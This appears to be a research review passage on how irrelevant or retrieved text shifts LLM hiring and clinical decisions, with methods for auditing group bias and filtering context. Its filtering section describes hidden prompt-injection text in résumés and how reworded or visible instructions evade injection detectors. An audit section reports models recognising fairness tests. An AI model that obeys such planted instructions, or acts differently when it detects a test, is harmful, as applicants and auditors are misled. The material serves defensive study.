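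The length of added text seems to matter less than how closely it resembles the relevant facts. In *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score across 11 tests by 9%, while text written to resemble the question lowered it by 38%. On BBQ, the stereotype benchmark described earlier, the model's score fell from 94.0 to 90.0 with random documents and to 60.5 with the similar text. The paper's discussion attributes the 60.5 to random text, but its results table lists that score under the similar text. For a screening agent, another nurse's employment history may therefore be more distracting than a canteen menu of the same length.

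### Models that resist distraction

Some newer models lose little accuracy when given irrelevant details. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models logic problems with up to 20 extra rules that used the same terms as the real rules but could not affect any conclusion. With 20 extra rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 98.8% and GPT-5.4's from 98.1% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell further, from 85.9% to 76.6%. Padding the problems without adding rules had little effect, which is further evidence against simple dilution.

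Strong reasoning ability does not guarantee that a model will resist irrelevant details. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that most of the open-weight models it tested coped with 32 irrelevant rules, and some still answered every problem correctly with 128. The accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% with 64 rules, while some ordinary models remained reliable. Lee and colleagues found that when distractions were present, reasoning models became less accurate as their reasoning grew longer.

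These logic results may not carry over to decisions about people. Scoring an applicant takes judgement, so irrelevant details can change a close decision more easily than they can in a logic problem, which has one provable answer that a model can check each rule against. Small average losses can also hide large changes in individual cases, as they did for other models in the first section's experiment with made-up words.

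Researchers disagree about whether tools make distraction worse. Lee and colleagues report that giving models tools improved their results on clean inputs but worsened them on inputs with distractions. In *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), distracting text lowered accuracy on maths problems by about 1 to 10 points when models reasoned without tools. Models with a calculator scored much lower, even without distractions. On the original problems, GPT-4.1 mini scored 75% with the calculator and 93% without it. Someone who compared the models only on distracting inputs could have mistaken this drop in accuracy for greater sensitivity to distraction.

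An irrelevant conversation can also affect how an agent does later research. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) persuaded agents to change their stance on a controversial topic and then gave them an unrelated web research task. The agents took 56% longer and visited 16% more websites than in the baseline. Most of these tests used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and none involved decisions about people. If a screening agent behaved similarly, an unrelated chat with a recruiter could change how thoroughly it researched the next applicant.

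### When a distraction becomes a group gap

A distraction can produce a gap between groups because it is more common in one group's files or because the model gives it more weight for that group. For any one detail, both causes enter the same calculation:

*average shift for a group = share of its files with the detail × average shift when the detail is present*

Suppose typing errors lower a patient's chance of an appointment by 10 percentage points, whoever the patient is. If 10% of native speakers' messages and 30% of other patients' messages contain them, the groups lose 1 point and 3 points on average. The gap is 2 points, although the model treats every typing error alike. Now suppose typing errors occur in 20% of both groups' messages but lower native speakers' chances by 5 points and other patients' by 15. The average losses are again 1 point and 3 points. A test that adds the same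 errors to both groups' messages would detect only the second problem. A hospital also has to count how often the errors occur in each group's real messages to detect the first.

Gourabathina and colleagues added extra spaces to men's and women's messages alike, and women suffered more errors, which is an example of unequal weight. The researchers chose typing errors and extra spaces partly to represent patients with limited English or little experience with computers. They did not measure how often those patients make such errors, so the study does not show how large a gap would result from differences in frequency.

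Valkanova and Yordanov point out that the gender with more applicants may be chosen more often because its members are more likely to have decoys, which an auditor could mistake for a preference for that gender. With GPT-3.5, a decoy raised a candidate's chances only when the two had the same gender. Suppose eight men and two women apply for a job, and each applicant has a 5% chance of being a decoy for any other applicant of the same gender. Each man has seven other men who could be his decoy, and each woman has one other woman, so the probability of having at least one decoy is about 30% for a man and 5% for a woman.

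## Measuring how much retrieved text changes decisions

If a nursing applicant's score falls from 7 to 6 after the agent reads a web page, the page may be the cause, or the score may have changed by chance. To test whether such a page harms one group more than another, an auditor has to separate its effect from this random variation, from the effect of the applicants' names, and from the effects of the test itself, such as the order in which applicants appear. Recent audits have mostly changed only the names and added no retrieved text, but their methods and mistakes can help auditors design a test that includes it.

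### How often a decision changes by itself

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor of an agent that makes clinical decisions, meaning how often its decisions differ between identical runs. They ran the agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients and compared every pair of runs for the same patient. The decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

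The amount of noise depends on the settings as well as the model. Taking the majority decision of five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero made three of four locally run models give the same decisions on every run, but the decisions of a model the researchers accessed over the internet still varied. An employer therefore has to measure the noise floor on its own system, with the settings it will use.

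Many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes when only the person's name or group changes. Suppose an applicant's chance of being shortlisted is *p* under one name and *q* under another. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

*expected flip rate = average noise floor + (q − p)²*

where the noise floor under the first name is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and likewise for *q*. If the chances are 50% and 60%, the two noise floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the expected flip rate is 50%. A disadvantage of 10 percentage points has raised the flip rate by a single point, so a flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence that an agent is fair.

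Counting how many flips go in each direction works better. In the same example, 30 pairs in every 100 favour the second name and 20 favour the first, and this imbalance is much easier to detect than one extra flip. This count can still miss shifts that cancel out, like the canteen menu's opposite effects on two applicants in the first section. To find them, an auditor has to run each file many times with the text and many times without it.

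### Six groups compared with two runs

An auditor can also go wrong by comparing the noise floor with the wrong quantity. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found this error in an earlier draft of their own paper, *AgentFairBench*. Their benchmark consists of invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients. The model judges six versions of each profile that differ only in the name, which suggests a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In hiring, it decides whether to advance the applicant and gives a score from 0 to 100.

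The draft subtracted the lowest of the six scores from the highest and divided this range by the average difference between two identical runs. The result was about 2.4, which the researchers read as a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers usually lie further apart than two random numbers do. If scores follow a bell curve, the average range is 2.53 standard deviations for six scores and 1.13 for two. Dividing one by the other gives 2.25, so a model that ignored names would still appear to have a disparity 2.25 times its noise, which accounts for almost all of the reported 2.4.

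| Number of groups | Average range, in standard deviations | Apparent disparity if names have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.73 |

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model rejects each person at random 10% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs are not unanimous 47% of the time, or 2.6 times as often.

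The remedy is to estimate from repeated runs how widely six scores would spread through noise alone, and to compare the spread of the six observed scores with that estimate. With the mistaken comparison, the spread appeared to exceed the noise in 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and instructions. With the corrected one, it did so in 10. In most of those 10, the model's scores varied so little between repeated runs that the estimated noise was close to zero, so the ratio of spread to noise meant little.

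Morla and colleagues also used a test that needs no noise floor. They shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the group averages differed as much as they did in the real data. If names have no effect, the real data should look like the shuffled data. This test can detect a preference that recurs across profiles even if it is too small to widen the range of scores.

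### What two name-only audits found

In the shuffling test, 4 of 34 combinations showed a consistent difference between groups, all of them in hiring. Three models from Anthropic's Claude family and the small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions in total. In all four combinations, White men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on the 100-point scale.

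A small difference in scores can matter more near a cut-off. In one of the four combinations, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of the applications with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. These percentages come from 24 profiles, which the researchers chose to include borderline cases, so they do not estimate the gap in a real applicant pool. The researchers recommend that anyone repeating the test use at least 36 profiles with three runs each.

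*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used 36 profiles from the same benchmark, 12 each for hiring, lending and triage, with 40 names and five newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. To test whether this also happens in the three fields, Vohra and Ravikiran had the models rate applications from 1 to 5, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four, using 40,726 requests in total.

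The researchers planned 36 comparisons, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White names, and women's names against men's, in three fields and three formats. About two of these would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold. None of the 36 passed it. The hiring result closest to a preference was that Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants on the five-point scale, in the same direction as the AgentFairBench result.

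Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether their study was too small to detect an effect. They added artificial disparities to the triage rankings and tried to recover them. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish added disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. They also calculated the largest effect that remained consistent with the data. In hiring, any ranking penalty for Black applicants was at most 0.052 places in a list of four, below the largest penalty in the charitable-aid study (0.067). In lending and triage, they could not rule out a penalty of that size.

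Both audits found that names alone have little effect on hiring scores in these models. But they took their profiles from the same source, so their matching results are weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources.

### Order, recognition and uneven samples

In the second audit, the order in which applicants were listed affected their ranking at least as much as their names did. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average. In standard deviations, this effect was about twice the largest effect of any group of names, though the difference could be due to chance. One hidden sentence in a résumé had a much larger effect, a gain of 4.2 places among ten applicants.

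An auditor cannot correct for position effects by subtracting a standard amount, because their size varies. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), some small models without post-training changed 38% to 73% of their answers to questions from the stereotype benchmark BBQ when the answer options swapped places. They changed at most 4.2% when the researchers reran the questions in a new shuffle. The safest method is to put every applicant in every position equally often.

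Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four copies of one application under names from four racial groups, the models always ranked all four equally. The models always chose a test of fairness when asked to pick the purpose of the request from a list, and described it that way 89% of the time when asked to answer in their own words.

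This does not prove that the models hid a preference, because four identical applications deserve equal ranks anyway. The models also ranked the copies equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, and they called those requests fairness tests just as often. The list of purposes was a poor measure of recognition, because the models chose fairness for 74% of the sets that contained no contrast between groups.

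The researchers had more success with a disguised version, in which each set contained four applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that each group appeared at each quality level equally often. When asked to answer in their own words, the models called only 2% of these sets fairness tests. An experiment on retrieved text could use the same disguise. If files are identical except for one shocking web page, the model might become unusually careful, so the experiment should place the page among ordinary search results and use files that differ from one another.

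Another error came from the sample. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants. The researchers then noticed that the applications with Black names were weaker. Under the original instructions, those applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points. Agents that choose their own searches could cause the same error, because applicants with a web page in their file may differ in other ways from applicants without one.

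### Why other audits find gaps

Keita and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in November 2026. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, all five models gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

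The male and female versions of the résumés also described the candidates differently. A woman might be "understanding" and a "people manager", while a man was "technical" and a "technical lead". To separate the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns, the researchers swapped the descriptions between the male and female versions of 300 résumés. Masculine descriptions raised the salary in all four models they could still test, whether the model acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. With the descriptions held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary in three of the four models as the ordinary recruiter and in one as the senior expert. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. An audit that changes only the name can measure at most part of that effect,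 and it misses the effect of the descriptions.

The question also differed. A model can lower a salary estimate by 1% without changing its decision to interview someone, and a 1-to-5 score is too coarse to record such a small change.

The models were older too, and included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was the only one of their 14 models to favour White applicants significantly, by 2.12 percentage points. They could measure this gap because they tested 24,024 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5 made different decisions within only 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. At the same rates, an audit of 200 pairs would find about eight favouring the White name and four favouring the Black name, a difference that chance could easily produce.

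Some gaps involve traits that neither name-only audit varied, such as age. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open-weight models choose between two applicants, and changed the name and graduation year of one. The models mostly favoured Black, female and younger applicants. The age gap was the largest, at 1.2 to 12.7 points against applicants over 45. A graduation year also shows how recent the degree is, so this gap may not be due to age alone.

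A résumé can signal ethnicity and gender even without a name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés for Singapore in which the only such signals were details like languages and hobbies. Résumés suggesting Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those suggesting Malay or Indian women. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals of the same group can lead to different conclusions about whether a model is biased.

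Two names from the same group may give different results. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared White men with seven other groups of patients. Gemma 3 12B rated the other groups' pain an average of 0.13 points higher than that of a White man named Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of one named Todd Walsh. An audit that used only Greg Baker could have mistaken a quirk of that name for a bias against White men. Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of the study's 1,386 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

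The choice of which results to keep can also produce disagreement. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 506 everyday situations in which models playing people of different groups made different choices. The researchers searched for such situations, discarded those without a significant difference, and tried again up to three times. With four attempts, chance alone would produce a significant result for at most about 19% of topics. They found one for 63%, so most of the differences are probably real. But because they kept only significant differences, the collection does not show how often agents treat groups differently, as the researchers point out.

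These audits suggest that names alone have small effects in recent models, but that other cues, older models and other questions can produce larger ones. The audits do not show how a retrieved page would change decisions. Morla and colleagues define a condition with retrieved text but leave it out of the first version of AgentFairBench to keep its effects separate from those of the agent's structure. In that version, the model can ask for more information, but no tool runs and nothing comes back. Vohra and Ravikiran used tool calls only to submit the model's decision.

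### The missing test

*Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) comes close to measuring whether a particular retrieved text makes a model treat groups unequally. It puts different demographic descriptions before the same input to small models with retrieval, and counts how often the output changes. The count shows how sensitive the models are to the person described, but it includes any noise and does not isolate the effect of the retrieved text.

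To measure that, an auditor can run the same applications under two groups of names and with three kinds of context: no added text, the page under study, and a neutral page of the same length and format. AgentFairBench uses a similar control for its instructions, with one version that asks the model to reason and another of almost the same length that does not. Suppose the page under study is a crime report, the neutral page is an article about bus timetables, and the shortlisting rates are as follows (the numbers are invented).

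| Names | No added text | Bus timetables | Crime report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 52% | 50% | 47% |
| Group B | 51% | 48% | 40% |

Compared with the bus article, the crime report lowers group A's rate by 3 points and group B's by 8. The extra effect on group B is the difference between these two differences:

*(40 − 48) − (47 − 50) = −8 − (−3) = −5 points*

Statisticians call this calculation a difference-in-differences, and its result an interaction. Bone and colleagues use this method to estimate how post-training changes the gap between groups.

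With the crime report in the file, group B is 7 points behind. It is 1 point behind with no added text and 2 points behind with the bus article, so the crime report's content accounts for 5 points. Without the neutral bus article, the auditor would have attributed 6 points to the report. The experiment with employers' careers pages had no neutral text like this. It compared prompts that included the company text with much shorter ones, so length could explain part of the larger racial gap.

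An interaction of zero would mean that the page affects both groups equally, but the agent could still be wrong to use it. For example, a crime report from another city should not lower either group's rate.

The auditor should use many names for each group, because a single name can have its own effect. Pages can too, so the auditor also needs several crime reports and several neutral articles. The starting rates should be near the middle so that they can rise or fall. In one of the pain study's two sets of cases, 9 of 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for another group to receive more.

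The agent should also receive the page through its own search tool, with the search results fixed in advance so that every applicant's file gets the same text. Bellibatlu and colleagues do something similar with medical tests, whose results depend on the patient's case and never on the patient's group. A second experiment could let the agent search freely, to find out whether it looks up one group more often than the other. Combining the two experiments would make it hard to tell whether the agent had read different pages or treated the same page differently.

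### How many runs it takes

Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation has three steps:

1. With *n* independent runs and a shortlisting rate near 50%, the variance of the measured rate is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*, or 0.25 ÷ *n*.
2. The interaction combines four rates, so its variance is four times as large, 1 ÷ *n*, and its standard error is 1 ÷ √*n*.
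3. For 80% power at 5% significance, the true effect must be 2.80 standard errors, the multiplier that Young and Matthews also use. Setting 2.80 ÷ √*n* equal to 0.05 gives *n* = (2.80 ÷ 0.05)² = 3,136.

The test therefore needs about 3,100 runs for each combination of names and text, or about 12,500 for the four that enter the calculation. Including the two combinations without added text brings the total to about 18,800. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs.

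| Interaction to detect | Runs per combination | Runs for four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 196 | 784 |
| 10 points | 784 | 3,136 |
| 5 points | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 2 points | 19,600 | 78,400 |

Detecting a 5-point gap between two groups would take only about 1,570 runs per group, or about 3,100 in all. Detecting that a retrieved page affects the two groups differently takes four times as many, so an audit large enough to find a gap between names may be far too small to find a difference in the page's effect.

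These measurements can be inexpensive. Morla and colleagues report that 1,080 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $2.20. At that rate, 18,800 requests would cost about $40. Including web pages would raise the cost by making the requests longer, and a larger model would also cost more.

Making the runs independent is harder. Running one résumé 3,100 times gives a precise answer about that résumé but little information about others. In one part of the pain study, Young and Matthews had only six cases. However many times they ran each case, the smallest possible *p*-value, reached if all six showed an effect in the same direction, was 2 ÷ 64, or 0.031, which is too large to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons.

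Using each application in every combination can reduce the number needed, because differences in quality between applicants then cancel out. With one run per combination, the formula is approximately

*number of applications = 7.84 × (2f + s²) ÷ d²*

Here *f* is the noise floor as a proportion, *s* is the standard deviation of the true interaction across applications, *d* is the average interaction to detect, and 7.84 is 2.80 squared. If every decision is a coin toss and the page has the same effect on every application, then *f* is 0.5, *s* is 0, and the formula again gives 3,136 applications. If the noise floor is 8.7%, as in the clinical experiment, and the interaction has a standard deviation of 20 points, it gives about 670. An auditor can estimate *f* and *s* from a small pilot with repeated runs before deciding how many applications to collect.

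The same arithmetic applies to a result of no difference. With 3,136 independent runs per combination, the 95% confidence interval around the interaction extends about 3.5 points in each direction. With 500 runs, it extends almost 9 points, so an audit of that size could measure an interaction of exactly zero even if the page lowered one group's rate of favorable decisions by several points more than the other's.

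## Filtering what the agent reads

An employer that finds a web page shifting its agent's scores can try context filtering, which means removing, masking or labelling retrieved text before the model that makes the decision reads it. Some filters target text that a person cannot see, some target text that is irrelevant to the decision, and some target details that reveal an applicant's race or sex. Any of them can also remove evidence that the applicant needed, so an employer has to measure how much of that evidence is lost as well as how much unwanted text the filter catches.

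### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for the hidden text in hireEZ's résumés. Both look for a mismatch between the text a file reader extracts and the page a person sees. The Hybrid Cascade Detector begins with four measurements on each piece of text in the PDF:

1. It flags type smaller than about 4 points.
2. It treats the colour of the text and the colour behind it as two points, with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255 as coordinates, and flags the text if the points are less than 15 apart.
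3. It turns the area around the text into an image and flags the text if brightness hardly varies there (a standard deviation below 3).
4. It flags the text if less than 1.5% of that image differs from the background.

On a white page (RGB 255, 255, 255), text in the colour (250, 250, 250) is 8.7 away from the background, so the detector flags it. White text on a dark blue banner passes because the detector compares it with the banner. For the few résumés with flagged text, GPT-5 reads only the flagged excerpts and classifies each as an attempt at manipulation or an accident. A résumé is flagged if at least one excerpt is classified as an attempt.

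The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, which has no such rules, gives GPT-5 an image of every page and all the extracted text. It prompts the model to identify words that are in the text but not visible in the images, and to decide whether someone hid them on purpose.

| | Hybrid Cascade Detector | Visual Discrepancy Analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés flagged, of 62,029 | 793 | 602 |
| Flags that were correct | 86.1% | 92.7% |
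| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.8 seconds |
| Cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Estimate for about 200,000 résumés | 75 hours, $20 | 1,380 hours, $2,680 |

The researchers checked flagged résumés by hand to measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. Both detectors flagged 517 of the résumés, and the 100 of these that the researchers checked all contained deliberately hidden text. When only the first detector flagged a résumé, 60 of the 100 flags checked were correct. When only the second did, 41 of 85 were correct. An employer could therefore run the cheap detector on every file and use the expensive one to confirm its flags, but the expensive one sometimes reported that visible text was hidden.

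The number of résumés with hidden text that the detectors missed is much less certain. The researchers checked 100 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found no hidden text. But that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be about 1,800 of the 61,151 cleared résumés, more than twice the roughly 720 real cases the detectors found.

### Why general detectors fail on résumés

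Zhang and colleagues also tested three general detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptGuard is a classifier trained on known attacks. PromptArmor asks a reasoning model whether a text contains an injection. DataSentinel uses a model made especially sensitive to injected instructions, and flags a text when that model responds to one. The counts of honest résumés flagged, given below, are calculated from the reported precision and the number of attacks caught.

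| Detector | Injected résumés caught, of 100 | Honest résumés flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | about 9,600 | 0.9% |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% |

DataSentinel flagged 87% of the résumés that contained hidden injected text and about 97% of those that didn't. A résumé it flagged was therefore less likely to contain hidden text than one it passed.

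Even a far better detector would raise many false alarms, because hidden text is rare:

*precision = r × p ÷ [r × p + f × (1 − p)]*

Here *p* is the share of résumés with hidden text, *r* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest résumés that it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector catches 87% of the résumés with hidden text and flags 1% of the honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 résumés had hidden text, it would flag 87 of them and 99 honest ones, so more than half of the people it flagged would be innocent. The Hybrid Cascade Detector reaches 86% because it flags only about 0.2% of honest résumés.

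PromptArmor and PromptGuard miss so much because they look for orders, while over 90% of the hidden text in real résumés is information. If the 100 test cases had the usual mix, about ten of them contained an order, so PromptArmor's seven catches could include most of the orders and none of the hidden data. No analysis of the words alone can find hidden data, because the file reader has already discarded the page's appearance. (The comparison does favour hireEZ. The 100 injected résumés were ones that both of its own detectors had flagged, so the test contained no case that those detectors miss.)

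Barach argues that this puts applicants in a dilemma. Rewording an instruction can get it past a filter for familiar phrases, but if the applicant hides the reworded instruction, a filter for concealed text can catch it, and if they leave it visible, a recruiter could notice it. ResumeShield's detector missed 4 of 72 synthetic attacks, and all four were reworded instructions in visible text. A false qualification in visible text avoids this dilemma because it gives a recruiter no reason to be suspicious.

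### Deleting the text or rejecting the person

An employer that rejects every flagged applicant can turn away honest people whose files were flagged because of a watermark or a template. Deleting the hidden text and assessing the rest of the file removes the advantage of hiding text, while taking only decoration from an honest applicant's file. Barach recommends passing the agent only the text that a reader would see and sending flags to a person for review.

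Barach also expects false flags to affect some applicants more than others, because unusual formatting depends on the templates and software a person has access to. ResumeShield's tests could not measure this because they produced no false flags on 32 clean synthetic résumés. An employer could check for it by comparing how often its detector flags files made with different templates and looking at who uses each template.

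Deleting text can still do harm if nobody knows about it. If a designer sets employment dates in very pale grey, the filter might delete them, and the designer might then get a low score for leaving them out. ResumeShield leaves a marker wherever it removes an instruction, so a recruiter can find out what the model did not receive.

### Relevance and usefulness

Hidden text leaves traces in a file that a filter can detect, but an irrelevant note, such as one about parking, looks like any other note. To remove it, a filter has to judge what matters to the decision. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, groups the methods into extracting useful sentences, pruning the rest, and restructuring the text, for example as a summary or a database.

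The simplest way to filter documents is to ask a language model whether each one is relevant. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that this raised the share of real evidence among the selected documents from under half to about three quarters when the distracting documents came from other questions. Asking once worked at least as well as asking several times. Documents written to support a plausible wrong answer were harder to separate from the evidence, but filtering still improved the model's answers.

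The documents that a relevance filter misses are the ones that do the most damage, as *The Distracting Effect* (2025) also found. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), changing one retrieved document so that it conflicted with the evidence cut a model's accuracy on medical exam questions from 35.1% to 22.8%. A relevance filter can therefore remove most of the irrelevant text and still leave the part that would change the decision.

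Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, found that relevance scores barely predicted how good a model's answers would be. When the model received five passages, higher relevance sometimes went with worse answers, which the researchers attribute to repetition and small contradictions. They proposed scoring each passage by how much more certain it makes the model:

*information gain = uncertainty without the passage − uncertainty with it*

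Uncertainty is 0 when the model puts all its probability on a single token at each step, and 1 when it spreads its probability evenly over the leading candidates. The filter drops any passage whose gain falls below a threshold. In a typical test with several passages, filtering improved the average answer score by about 12% to 20% and cut the model's input by more than three quarters.

Song and colleagues tested factual questions, so they could check that greater certainty came with better answers. In decisions about people, a passage can make a model certain and wrong. Suppose a model is equally likely to give an applicant a 6 or a 7, so its uncertainty is 1. A hostile blog post moves it to 90% for the 6, which lowers its uncertainty by 0.53, to 0.47. The applicant's reply, tested alone, moves it to 60% for the 7, which lowers its uncertainty by 0.03, to 0.97. A filter with a threshold of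 0.05 would keep the post and discard the reply.

Pruning can also remove important information by accident. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that its method occasionally did so, which slightly lowered accuracy. Filters can also keep outdated facts. A common shortcut is to train a filter to select the parts of a text that a larger model attends to, but *Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) found that larger models also attended to outdated facts that their answers did not use. On a task that required combining several facts, filters trained this way succeeded between 36% and 98% of the time, depending on the training run. Filters trained to select passages that changed the answer when hidden succeeded at least 99% of the time. A filter trained on attention might keep an old suspension in a nurse's licensing history and drop the entry showing that it was lifted.

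### Finding the one sentence that misleads

Hong and colleagues had shown that blocking a model's attention to a distracting sentence restores its accuracy on medical questions, if one knows which sentence to block. Their method, EXCISE, tries to find it:

1. Block each sentence in turn and measure how far the model's favourite answer loses its lead over the runner-up.
2. Select the sentence whose removal weakens the favourite most.
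3. Compare the model's internal representation of that sentence with its representation of the rest of the case.
4. Block the sentence only if it fits the case much less well than the other sentences do.

The comparison in the third step is necessary because the most influential sentence in an ordinary case often describes a key symptom. Accuracy on questions without added distractions fell by about 8 to 10 points when the comparison was left out, but only 1.5 to 2.1 points when it was included.

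Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how many cases contain a distraction. The filter breaks even when their share equals

*loss on clean cases ÷ (gain on distracted cases + loss on clean cases)*

The table applies this to the reported results. Hong and colleagues selected the "worst-case" sentences for being misleading, and the "ordinary" ones come from the earlier benchmark by Vishwanath and colleagues. Losses and gains are in percentage points.

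| Model | Loss on clean cases | Gain, worst-case | Break-even share | Gain, ordinary | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 22.8 | 7% | 10.7 | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 16.7 | 11% | 5.0 | 30% |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 1.5 | 21.4 | 7% | 7.5 | 17% |

A clinic using the Llama model would make more mistakes with the filter than without it unless nearly a third of its cases contained an ordinary distracting sentence.

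Hiring could be even harder for EXCISE, because it blocks sentences that are influential and unlike the rest of the file. It could block a register entry showing that a nurse has lost her licence if the rest of her record is spotless. Hong and colleagues tested the method only on multiple-choice medical questions, and it needs access to the model's internals, so nobody knows how often it would wrongly block such evidence about job applicants.

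### Rewriting the file before deciding

A model can also rewrite a case without the irrelevant parts and then decide from the new version. This method can be used with any model, but how much it helps depends on whether the rewrite leaves out the distracting sentence. In tests by Hong and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B kept that sentence in 16% to 37% of its rewrites, depending on the kind of sentence, and its accuracy rose by 15 points. Qwen3-8B kept it in 86% to 91%, and its accuracy rose by less than 3 points.

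Rewriting can also reduce differences between people who describe the same facts differently. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices. One patient spoke of money and work, and the other spoke of family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. In one case, the patient denied having hallucinations by saying, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most of the models tested diagnosed a dementia known for hallucinations, although most had chosen the right disease from the clinician's version.

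Across 11 models, accuracy was 9.8 points lower when accounts were written in the patients' voices than in the clinician's. Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke reduced the gap by only 14%. When each model first rewrote the account as a clinical summary, the gap fell to 4.7 points, mainly because accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. Having the models fill in a fixed form narrowed the gap about as much, but accuracy was 7.1 points lower than with the summary. The form had no field for some useful facts, such as remedies the patient had tried.

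The rewrites kept 96% of the facts in the clinician's version but 84% and 81% of those in the patients' versions. If a diagnosis depends on three facts and each survives independently, all three survive in 88% of the clinician's cases but 53% of cases at the 81% rate. When Singh and colleagues accounted for lost facts, they could no longer detect the remaining gap. About a third of the rewrites of patients' accounts also gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, typically eight years off. The patients' versions were longer than the clinician's and were generated with a more random model setting, so manner of speech may not explain the whole original gap.

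Rewriting the text works less well when the model doing the rewriting has the same bias. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, added doctors' disparaging phrases to invented medical notes without changing the medical facts. For example, instead of saying that discomfort limited a patient's movement, a note said that the patient had made a poor effort in the test. All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tended to choose less intensive care, and a single such sentence could change a decision. The researchers gave the models definitions of stigmatising language and asked them to rewrite the notes neutrally before deciding. This helped less than letting the models reason for longer, which itself only partly reduced the bias.

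The two experiments' results probably differ because money worries and metaphors are easy to separate from symptoms, while "poor effort" looks like a medical finding. Huang and colleagues suggest that models have trouble identifying the language that influences them. If a recruiter notes that an applicant "claims" to have run a ward, a rewrite could keep that word for the same reason.

### Masking names, languages and hobbies

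Models can infer an applicant's ethnicity and sex from other details in a résumé even when the name is removed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* took 100 nameless synthetic résumés for jobs in Singapore and added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two sexes. When asked to guess, the models had F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for sex. F1 counts both wrong guesses and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1.

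The researchers then took the lines away in stages and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess again.

| Lines left in the résumé | Ethnicity | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
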